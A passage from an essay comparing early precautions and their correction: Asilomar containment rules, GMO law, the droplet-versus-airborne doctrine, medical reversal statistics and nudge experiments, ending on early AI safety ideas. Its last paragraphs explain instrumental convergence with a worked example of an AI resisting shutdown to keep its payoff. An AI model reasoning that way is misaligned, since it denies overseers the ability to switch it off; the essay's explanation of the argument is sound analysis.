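The participants expected biological barriers to be more effective than physical ones such as airlocks. They wanted bacteria too fragile to live outside a laboratory, and vectors (the viruses or loops of DNA that carry a gene into a cell) that couldn't spread to other hosts. They also wanted to postpone some experiments, including any that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

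The participants acknowledged that nobody knew how well laboratory bacteria survived in the wild, or whether bacteria with animal genes in them could infect animals. So they called their grades "interim assignments", wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning, and proposed annual meetings to reassess the risks. They also asked for research on the hazards. Molecular biologists didn't normally do such work, so they would need help from specialists in bacterial infection.

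In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these proposals into rules for the scientists it paid. The NIH Guidelines had four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one designed for dangerous pathogens. They also had three levels of biological containment for the usual host, the bacterium *E. coli*:

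- EK1 was K-12, the standard laboratory strain.
- EK2 was a strain so disabled that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory.
- EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness had also held up in tests on animals or people.

A researcher could trade one kind of containment for the other. Copying primate DNA, for example, required either P3 with an EK3 host or P4 with an EK2 host. Laboratories still use a similar graded scale, Biosafety Levels 1 to 4, and Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels on it.

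The rules reached well beyond research funded by NIH. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Johnson (1982) told Congress that other federal agencies had adopted them and that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily.

### How quickly the rules loosened

In June 1977 specialists in infection met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that researchers couldn't turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic pathogen by inserting DNA. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH, with their colleagues, then tried something close to a worst case. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The rules required them to do this in a P4 laboratory. In 1979 they reported that none of the mice that ate the living bacteria caught the virus.

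NIH had already relaxed the rules in December 1978, after a long struggle. In January 1980 most experiments with K-12 dropped to P1. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, joined a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. NIH kept them compulsory for its grant holders, but in April 1982 it lifted most of the remaining bans.

The strict version made some research harder while it was in force. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert travelled to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it needed a P4 laboratory to work on the human insulin gene.

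Containment is the clearest example so far of an early safety measure that people corrected. It was very influential, and in hindsight looser rules would have been enough for most experiments, but it fails the test of persistence because NIH dropped the unnecessary restrictions within a few years of the first good evidence. The rules had been announced in advance as temporary, researchers did the experiments that could show they were too strict, and a single agency had the power to change them.

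The case is also less encouraging because NIH consulted the same scientists who found the rules a burden, so it was under constant pressure to loosen them. If the rules had been too weak, few of those scientists would have had a reason to push for stricter ones. Asilomar therefore shows that a field can quickly relax a precaution its own members dislike, which is much easier than tightening one.

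### What Asilomar left out

The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with "potential biohazards". The agenda left out biological weapons, the genetic modification of people, and the question of who should decide what research goes ahead. The historian Charles Weiner summarised it as "the means, not the ends", as quoted by GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified crops.

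Berg defended the choice in later essays. He argued that the meeting was short and had an urgent question to settle, while gene therapy and its ethical problems were still speculative. He also pointed out that researchers had since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

Critics reply that this record bears only on the question the scientists chose to ask. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), describes how the debate narrowed to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. The Falmouth participants agreed that it could not, but some still had doubts about other hazards, such as inserted genes passing from K-12 to hardier bacteria. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the politics of science, argue that governments learned from Asilomar that scientists should identify the risks first and the public should respond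 afterwards. They object that by then the important choices have been made for the public.

The critics are right that the agenda was narrow, and a broader one was available. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, wrote an open letter to the conference asking for a public say in the decisions. But it's much less clear that the narrow framing lasted, because ethics and public control both returned, at least in part, within about ten years. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents, most of them not scientists, studied the risks. The board let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The 1978 revision of the NIH rules added more members from outside science to the agency's advisory committee, and in the 1980s the committee began to review proposals for human gene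 therapy in public.

Asilomar's omission of biological weapons is harder to judge. The treaty that bans them came into force a month after the meeting, with no inspections, while the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a large weapons programme that would use the new genetic techniques. This was probably a greater danger than an accident with K-12, but none of the critics has shown that discussing weapons at Asilomar would have made a difference.

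The part of the framing that did last is the scope of the guidelines. They covered research according to the technique it used, so a project that used a dangerous natural microbe but no recombinant DNA fell outside them. Other rules covered many such projects, which limited the harm. NIH (2025) began an overhaul almost fifty years after the first edition, and NIH (2026) told biosafety staff that risks "don't exclusively depend on the technique used". According to NIH's *Request for Comment*, a draft policy from August 2026 will replace the guidelines once it is final. CITI Program, a training provider, notes that the draft extends oversight beyond recombinant work and sorts research by risk.

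This idea was not new in 2025. The scope probably lasted because other agencies had copied it, universities had built review committees around it, and the gap rarely caused anyone trouble. This makes the case more like the neglected export ciphers in TLS than like WEP.

### Regulating the product or the technique

The United States and Europe started from similar laboratory rules but later regulated crops differently. In 1986 the American government decided that existing agencies would regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws, based on what each product was and how people would use it. The European Union passed a separate law for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in 1990 and replaced it with Directive 2001/18 in 2001. Under the directive, an organism is a GMO if someone has altered its genetic material in a way that doesn't occur naturally through mating or recombination.

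The directive exempts plants made with older methods of causing mutations, because those plants had a long record of safe use. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which changes their DNA at random, and picked out the useful mutants. Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR let a breeder make one chosen change, sometimes the same change that radiation could have produced. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such newer methods were GMOs and didn't qualify for the exemption. Two plants with identical DNA could therefore face very different rules, depending on how breeders had made them.

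The American system has depended partly on how a plant was made, even though it is described as regulating the product. For decades the Department of Agriculture decided whether to review a modified plant largely based on whether its developer had used DNA from a plant pest, typically a bacterium that carries genes into plants. A developer who shot the same gene in on metal particles could avoid review. The department adopted a new rule in 2020 that exempted many simple edits, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024.

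Europe has now moved a good part of the way towards the product. On 17 June 2026 Parliament adopted a law on "new genomic techniques". Member states had already approved the text, as News.at's *EU-Parlament stimmt über Lockerungen für Neue Gentechnik ab* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories:

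- NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants.
- NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the GMO rules, with a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale.

A plant that breeders have engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide can't qualify as NGT-1, however small the change. The law applies two years after it enters into force, so summer 2028 at the earliest.

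ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 farming and food organisations were relieved by the approval. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports opponents' complaint that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders".

Whether the technique-based rule was worse than the alternative and lasted too long depends on what people want from it. If the aim is to catch dangerous plants, it was worse and did last too long. In 2012 the EU's food safety authority concluded that plants modified only with genes from species they could breed with posed hazards similar to those of conventional plants, and Parliament acted fourteen years later. But many supporters of the rule also want shoppers to know how companies made their food, and a rule about technique is the obvious choice for that purpose.

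The difference between American and European crop laws weakens the claim that Asilomar fixed the way governments think about gene technology, because we would then expect the laws to be similar. The later decisions of 1986, 1990 and 2001 mattered more. In Europe, the 2001 wording then proved hard to change because a new law needed the agreement of both Parliament and the member states, which had disagreed about GMOs for decades.

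### Asilomar, fifty years later

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The agenda included much of what the first meeting had left out. Inf'OGM's *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) lists biological weapons, organisms meant for use outside containment, and the framing of biotechnology's future as themes. Artists and civil society groups attended as well as scientists. A group on Indigenous biotechnologies produced its own declaration, recorded in Lee, Chen and Kong's *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (2025).

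This time the participants published a collection of "entreaties" instead of trying to agree on one statement. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10 percent of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. This allowed views that the 1975 format would have excluded, but it gave regulators nothing as usable as the four grades of containment from 1975.

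The new Asilomar conference didn't satisfy the critics either. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaigners and academics issued an open statement during the meeting that challenged its democratic legitimacy. They objected to scientists regulating themselves, which a longer agenda doesn't address.

### Where the five micrometres came from

Infection-control manuals have long divided respiratory diseases into two kinds. "Droplet" diseases spread in particles larger than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), which supposedly fall to the ground within a metre or two, and "airborne" diseases spread in smaller, floating particles called aerosols. Hospital staff treating a droplet disease wear surgical masks and keep patients apart. For an airborne disease they need respirators, which fit tightly and filter the air, and ideally a room whose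 air can't leak into the corridor.

The 5-micrometre boundary is too low. In still air, the speed at which a small particle falls grows roughly with the square of its diameter. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) cites figures that the engineer William Wells published in 1934, in which a 10-micrometre particle takes 10 minutes to fall 2 metres. A 5-micrometre particle should then take about 40 minutes, and a 100-micrometre one about 6 seconds. Wells put the boundary near 100 micrometres because larger drops hit the ground before they dry out, while smaller ones dry first and stay up. A 100-micrometre drop is 20 times as wide as a 5-micrometre one and weighs 8,000 times as much.

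Randall and colleagues traced the 5-micrometre figure back through the references in official guidelines. Many documents gave no source. Others led back to Wells, whose 1934 papers don't contain the figure. The number seems to come from research on workplace dust in the 1930s and 1940s, which found that only particles of about 1 to 5 micrometres reach the deepest part of the lungs. Tuberculosis bacteria have to get that far to infect someone, and in the 1960s tuberculosis was the one important disease that experts accepted as airborne. Writers of guidelines apparently confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. This last step is an inference, though a convincing one, because Randall and colleagues found no document that makes the link explicitly.

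People then copied the number without the reasons behind it, in an informational cascade. *The dispersion of spherical droplets in source–sink flows*, a physics paper written during the pandemic, repeats it as common medical practice.

### Chapin's doctrine

The cutoff was a late addition to an older doctrine. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces that doctrine to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, who published an influential book on infection in 1910. For centuries doctors had blamed disease on bad air, or miasma. By Chapin's time they knew that cholera spread through water and malaria through mosquitoes. Chapin believed that most other infections passed by touch or by spray at close range, and complained that he couldn't teach people to avoid contact while they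 were convinced the air was dangerous.

His position was reasonable for 1910, and his methods reduced infections in a new Providence hospital. But he went further than his evidence. He had found little proof that ordinary diseases spread through the air, and concluded that health officers could discard the idea as a working hypothesis.

There was already some evidence against him. In the 1890s Carl Flügge's team in Germany put out plates to catch bacteria from people who coughed and spoke, and waited up to five hours so that even fine particles would settle. Flügge called all these particles "droplets", but later readers took the word to mean only large, visible drops. This misreading helped lead them to cite his results as evidence that infection travels a metre or two, which he hadn't found.

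### How the word set the standard of proof

Chapin's successors treated droplets as the default. Anyone who thought a disease was airborne had to rule out every other route, whereas nobody had to prove that a disease spread by droplets. The most common argument for droplets was that people who are close to a patient catch the disease more often. But fine particles are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them, so both theories predict this. Bayes' rule shows how little the observation is worth:

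odds after = odds before × P(more infection at close range | droplets) / P(more infection at close range | airborne).

If both theories make the observation about equally likely, the fraction is close to one and the odds barely change. Researchers still counted the observation as support for droplet spread. Alexander Langmuir, later the first head of epidemiology at what became the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), worked on a study in which the army reduced crowding in barracks. Illness fell, and the researchers took this to confirm droplet spread, though more space also dilutes germs in the air.

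It took a two-year experiment, reported in 1962, to prove that tuberculosis spreads through the air. Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three of them a month became infected. None did in a second group, which breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria. Proof for measles and chickenpox came only in the 1980s, after doctors had documented outbreaks among people who were never in the same room as the patient.

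This case differs from the formal models, in which good public evidence can easily break a cascade. Here, ordinary findings couldn't overturn the doctrine because it was also the standard for what counted as good evidence.

### COVID-19 and the advice of 2020

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called the opposite claim misinformation. It recommended respirators for hospital staff only during certain procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. It told everyone else to keep their distance and wash their hands. In July, 239 scientists signed a letter asking health agencies to recognise airborne spread. In a scientific brief that month, WHO conceded that airborne spread was possible but kept the 5-micrometre boundary between droplets and aerosols.

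Jimenez and colleagues describe how WHO and CDC slowly and rather quietly came to accept airborne transmission. WHO began to promote ventilation in November 2020, which makes sense only if the virus can float. On 30 April 2021 it accepted that aerosols were important, but it did not use the word "airborne" until December 2021, on a web page. CDC posted an acknowledgement of airborne transmission in September 2020, removed it three days later, and accepted airborne transmission in May 2021.

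The word "airborne" affected both precautions and the research that officials trusted. Schools spent heavily on plastic screens, which stop spray but not floating particles, when they could have opened windows. Advice also understated the difference between indoors and outdoors. A review that WHO commissioned on airborne spread considered only whether researchers had collected live virus from the air. Nobody had collected the live pathogen from the air for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox either. Jimenez and colleagues found no equivalent review of the evidence for droplets, which WHO still called the main route.

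There was also some crowding out. According to Randall and colleagues, WHO's committee on infection control included several experts on handwashing and none on airborne disease.

Several of these authors spent 2020 arguing with WHO, so this is an account by one side of the dispute, the side that turned out to be right. They are persuasive about the physics and the double standard but less so about the damage, which they call serious without estimating it. It's also uncertain how much respirators would have helped. Mark Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers in four countries to wear either surgical masks or respirators while caring for COVID-19 patients. Roughly 10 percent of those assigned surgical masks and 9 percent of those assigned respirators caught the disease, a difference that could easily be chance. Many may have caught it outside work, so the trial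 doesn't show that respirators are useless, but it does make it harder to argue that the lack of them did great harm.

### New words, old precautions

WHO began a consultation on the vocabulary in November 2021 and published the result in April 2024. One draft alone drew 523 comments. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) drops the size boundary altogether. People exhale "infectious respiratory particles" of every size, and a disease that spreads in them spreads "through the air", in one or both of two ways:

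- Airborne transmission, or inhalation, means that someone breathes the particles in, at any distance.
- Direct deposition means that particles fly a short way and land on someone's mouth, nose or eyes.

"Airborne" now includes infection at close range. The old terms tied distance to mechanism, so any infection between two people in conversation counted as droplet spread.

Hospital precautions stayed as they were. WHO advised staff to keep using "droplet precautions" against direct deposition, and stated that short-range airborne spread doesn't automatically require full "airborne precautions". The reason, according to the report's annex on disagreements, is that if small particles can infect people at any distance, a cautious hospital might have to provide respirators and special rooms for many more diseases. The legal and financial consequences would be hardest on poor countries.

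This also helps to explain why officials were reluctant to call COVID-19 airborne in 2020. The word was supposed to describe how a disease spreads, but in hospitals it also triggered expensive obligations, and officials couldn't accept one without the other during a worldwide shortage of respirators. By separating the two, WHO made it easier to acknowledge that a disease is airborne, but postponed the argument about what hospitals should do.

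The droplet doctrine does well on the four tests. Chapin's influence is clear. Langmuir called him the greatest American epidemiologist, and Chapin's views still dominated CDC in the 1980s. A better alternative had existed since Wells drew his boundary in 1934. The doctrine persisted long after the tuberculosis experiment of 1962, although doctors made exceptions for a few diseases. In its most damaging form, as advice on COVID-19, it lasted about a year after the contrary evidence became strong.

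The test of cause is less clear-cut. Costs, shortages and the embarrassment of officials who had called the truth misinformation would have slowed any correction in 2020. But those pressures didn't exist decades earlier, when researchers misread studies like the one in the barracks. The early doctrine is the best explanation for that misreading. It probably also lasted because the advice it produced was partly right. Keeping away from a coughing person does reduce the risk, even if the reason is that their breath disperses with distance. Health officers who followed Chapin therefore saw infections fall and had little reason to doubt him.

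## Counts and experiments: how often early advice is reversed and what displaces what

Most of the cases so far became well known because something went wrong, so estimating how often early advice is reversed requires counting reversals across a whole body of advice. Medicine has the best counts of this kind because doctors write their advice down and researchers test some of it in trials.

### How often trials overturn established practice

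In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice doctors already used. The researchers called the result a reversal if the practice was no better than a lesser treatment. They counted 146 reversals and 138 reaffirmations, and the other 79 articles were inconclusive.

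Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) continued the count to 2017 in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, adding *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 and looking only at randomised trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* gives a similar count for cancer research.

| Journals | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
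|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40 percent |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24 percent |
| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13 percent |

Some of the reversed practices were precautions. National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those who wore the stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5 percent of those who didn't. The stockings also caused harm, with adverse events in 5 percent of the patients who wore them and 1 percent of those who didn't.

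The 40 percent in the first row is the share of retested practices that were reversed, not the share of all medicine that doesn't work. Researchers choose what to retest, and they probably prefer practices they already doubt. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them are useless. If researchers test 30 percent of the useless ones and 5 percent of the others, they will run 30 + 45 = 75 trials. Thirty of the 75, or 40 percent, will end in a reversal, although only 10 percent of all practices are useless.

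Selection can also hide failures. A company has little reason to pay for a new trial of something that already sells, so some useless practices may never be tested. Industry was the only funder of 9 percent of the trials behind the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues identified, but it funded between 35 and 49 percent of the trials in a large American registry in 2006–2014.

The definition of a reversal is also fairly generous, since a practice can qualify because a trial failed to show a benefit, even if the results were compatible with a worthwhile one. In a British trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, 17 percent fewer women in the screened group died of breast cancer, with a margin of error from 34 percent fewer to 4 percent more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list this as a reversal. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors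 on screening, went back to recommending mammograms every two years from age 40.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of each practice and dropped 19 candidates that a review contradicted. Reviews confirmed 209 of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive or didn't exist for the rest. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share from 24 to about 13 percent.

None of these percentages is a rate of lock-in. Doctors began to use pulmonary artery catheters, thin tubes that measure pressure near the heart, in the 1970s, and later used them widely for patients with heart failure. In a trial published in 2005, the catheters did not help keep these patients alive or out of hospital, and about twice as many patients had adverse events with them as without them. The practice had lasted about thirty years, but for most of that time no good trial contradicted it. It would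 pass the test of persistence only if doctors had kept using the catheters after 2005, and a count of trials can't show whether they did.

Some doctors probably do keep using a practice after evidence contradicts it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that it is hard to persuade practitioners to abandon an established practice. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that committed supporters of a practice may misinterpret or distort the evidence against it.

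*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes reversal from replacement, in which a better practice displaces a good one. Prasad and colleagues counted 756 replacements, about five times the number of reversals. Journals tend to publish successful new treatments, so the ratio is probably too high, but medicine clearly has little trouble letting new practices challenge old ones. It seems weaker at checking old practices when there is no new product to replace them.

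### How long strong recommendations last

Advice can end when a committee changes its mind, as well as when a trial overturns it. Mark Neuman and colleagues (2014) measured how often committees did this in American cardiology. They compared 11 guidelines, published by the two main professional bodies between 1998 and 2007, with their next editions. They looked only at Class I recommendations, the strongest kind, which tell doctors they should do something.

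Of the 619 recommendations, 495 (80 percent) remained in the next edition. The committees weakened or reversed 57 and left out 67. The omissions are hard to interpret, since a committee may drop a recommendation because it is wrong, because it has become obvious or because another guideline now covers it.

The quality of the original evidence made a clear difference:

| Basis of the recommendation | Kept in the next edition |
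|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5 percent |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0 percent |
| Expert opinion | 73.7 percent |

Neuman and colleagues avoided the worst problem with counting trials by following every strong recommendation in the guidelines, not only those that somebody chose to test. But their method measures stability rather than correctness, so a committee that never reconsidered anything would score 100 percent. The differences in the table suggest that these committees weren't simply copying the previous edition, because the original evidence would then have mattered less.

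The last row is the most relevant to a new danger, since early advice about one is nearly all expert opinion. Cardiology is an old field with plenty of patients to study, yet *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11 percent of the recommendations in American guidelines rested on the best grade of evidence and 48 percent on the lowest. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of more recent guidelines, from 2013 to 2024, reports that the best grade supported only 3 to 9 percent of recommendations in some areas, including heart rhythm disorders.

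Nearly three quarters of the opinion-based recommendations survived one revision, more than one might fear. That doesn't justify expecting the same in a field without cardiology's feedback, where a high survival rate could just mean that nobody has noticed the mistakes.

### What outsiders publish after a star dies

These counts don't show whether the people who lead a field keep others out. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on American biomedical research. The timing of a leading scientist's death usually has little to do with the state of the research.

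They started from 12,935 elite scientists and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. To define each star's subfields, they took the papers from the star's laboratory in the last five years before the death and found similar ones using a tool in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. The tool compares keywords, titles and abstracts and ignores who cites or works with whom, so the results aren't biased towards the star's friends. This gave 3,076 small subfields, averaging about 76 papers each by the year of the death.

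For comparison, they chose papers by living stars that had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and built subfields around those in the same way. One of the dead stars was Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003. His 1998 paper in *Science* had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

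effect = (after − before, where the star died) − (after − before, where the star lived).

The second bracket removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as a topic going out of fashion. Azoulay and colleagues left out the star's own papers, so the figures don't just reflect the end of the star's publishing after death.

After a star died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the subfield as a whole grew by about 5 percent, though that growth could be due to chance. The increase in papers by everyone else built up over several years and showed no sign of starting before the death. Research grants followed the same pattern as papers.

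The extra papers came mainly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The extra papers were also more likely than usual to be influential. The number of newcomers' papers among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise.

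Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist kept outsiders away while the stars were alive. In line with this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13 percent after the death of a star with more citations than the median, but by only about 4 percent, which could be chance, after the death of a less cited one. The stars apparently did not keep outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH grant panel, and three edited a journal.

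The star's allies may also have kept people out. Among the more eminent stars, the rise was about 14 percent where few or none of the star's close colleagues had sat on an NIH panel, and there was no rise where more of them had. Subfields whose members worked on very similar topics, or mostly wrote papers with one another, also attracted fewer newcomers. These comparisons are weaker than the main result because the star's death was close to random but the kind of subfield wasn't, and many of the differences are small enough to be chance.

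This is the best available evidence on causation, because a death removes one suspected obstacle and changes little else. It also shows crowding out that would be almost impossible to detect in a single case.

It is much less clear whether science was worse off. The outsiders didn't publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Citations measure attention, which is only a proxy for quality, and the new papers mostly didn't overturn what researchers in the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an earlier working paper that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the journal version they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous.

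Stars also aren't necessarily early entrants. Most of these scientists were leaders in established fields, and many had probably joined long after the founders. The rise came largely from the subfields of stars who died relatively young and was small for the oldest, which doesn't fit the picture of an aging founder keeping newcomers out. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping could even help a field at the beginning, when people need some shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's work.

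### Choosing a remedy and worrying about a harm

Crowding out can also happen among voters and officials, before any researcher is involved. A "nudge" changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by putting households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. Nudges are cheap and popular, and some economists worried that governments would use them in place of stronger measures. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, the economist Richard Thaler, who helped make nudges famous, remarked in 2017 that the only source given for this worry was a newspaper column. George Loewenstein, who co-wrote the column, then tested whether the worry was justified, working with David Hagmann and Emily Ho.

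In six experiments published in 2019, researchers asked people to imagine being a policymaker who could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax. Others could choose the tax, a nudge toward renewable electricity, both or neither, so choosing the nudge did not rule out the tax. In some later experiments, the researchers varied which policy people decided on first.

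| Participants and conditions | Support for the tax, alone or first | Support for the tax, with the nudge or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Online, first experiment | 70 percent | 55 percent |
| Online, repeat | 72 percent | 63 percent |
| Online, repeat with the tax's costs spelled out | 46 percent | 38 percent |
| Online, costs spelled out, green energy nudge | 45 percent | 26 percent |
| Online, costs spelled out, retirement savings nudge | 44 percent | 44 percent |
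| Online, tax first or nudge first | 61 percent | 43 percent |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76 percent | 59 percent |

The drops in the second and third rows could each be chance, but the overall pattern is hard to explain that way. In the retirement row, a nudge about pensions didn't reduce support for the tax, as it should have if people simply disliked approving two policies at once. The effect also ran in only one direction, since deciding on the tax first didn't make people less keen on the nudge. It appeared even among the policy graduates, about half of whom had held jobs that involved public policy.

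Participants seem to have wanted a less painful option. They expected the tax to be more painful than the nudge, and on average they rated the nudge as about equally effective or better, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. It went back up to 72 percent when people read in the nudge's description that it would make only a small difference to total emissions, and to 73 percent when they read instead that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80 percent throughout.

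The first of these two remedies, telling people how small the nudge's effect is, is more convincing. The second, telling them that they may get a tax cut, could make a carbon tax more popular even without a nudge, and the researchers had no group that read about the tax cut and considered the tax first. The first remedy is less open to this objection because it removes a reason for thinking that the tax is unnecessary. This suggests that people who introduce a weak safeguard can reduce the harm by being honest about how weak it is.

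These were hypothetical decisions that took a few minutes, and people are more generous in surveys than at the polls. Voters in left-leaning Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, with about 41 and 43 percent in favour. The difference between the groups may still carry over to real politics even if the level of support doesn't. But lawmakers also bargain, listen to lobbyists and return to the same subject year after year, and the experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain.

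Some critics similarly worry that talk of existential risk from AI, meaning the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* reports. The complaint is part of a longer dispute between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics.

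Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how serious they would be.

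In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the increase in the third experiment was almost the same. But the headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. In the third experiment, all groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

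One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the drop was borderline significant. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be chance.

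The two sets of experiments measured different things, so their results are compatible. Hagmann and colleagues asked people to choose remedies for one problem. Someone who believes that a nudge will deal with carbon emissions has less reason to accept a painful tax. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how much they worried about different harms. Worrying about one harm doesn't solve another, so participants could give both high ratings. Bad news about AI may well also make people more suspicious of it in general.

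The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper therefore claims more than the experiments can support. The experiments show that reading a few headlines doesn't make people less worried about present harms soon afterward. The control group had also lived through more than a year of news about AI and extinction, so any distraction that coverage had already caused would be present in every group. And the critics' complaint is largely about money, research posts and lawmakers' time, which are limited in a way that concern isn't. A funder with a fixed budget can care about both kinds of harm and still have to turn one down. To find out whether that has happened, someone would have to look at grants and legislation.

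The carbon tax experiments may be the closer parallel for AI policy. A company's voluntary safety promises resemble the nudge because they cost the public little and seem to address the same problem as a law. An obvious experiment would be to tell some people about the promises, tell others how little the promises bind the company, and ask both groups whether they still want the law.

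## AI safety's early ideas and vocabulary: what lasted and what was dropped

Critics who say that worries about extinction take money and research posts from other work are partly objecting to who arrived first. Between about 2000 and 2014, very few people wrote seriously about how to keep highly capable AI under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, supplied most of the ideas.

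### One agent with a fixed goal

Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a wide audience. They pictured a single AI that pulls far ahead of everyone else, perhaps by repeatedly improving its own design, and then pursues one fixed goal. In the usual formal version, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value of U, a score for how well the world matches its goal:

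best action = the *a* that maximises E[U | a].

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could become extremely intelligent without ever abandoning that goal.

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, builds on a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gains money, computing power and materials. Suppose being switched off is worth 0 to the agent and staying on is worth 2. Even without a survival instinct, the agent will resist shutdown whenever resisting lowers its payoff by less than 2.

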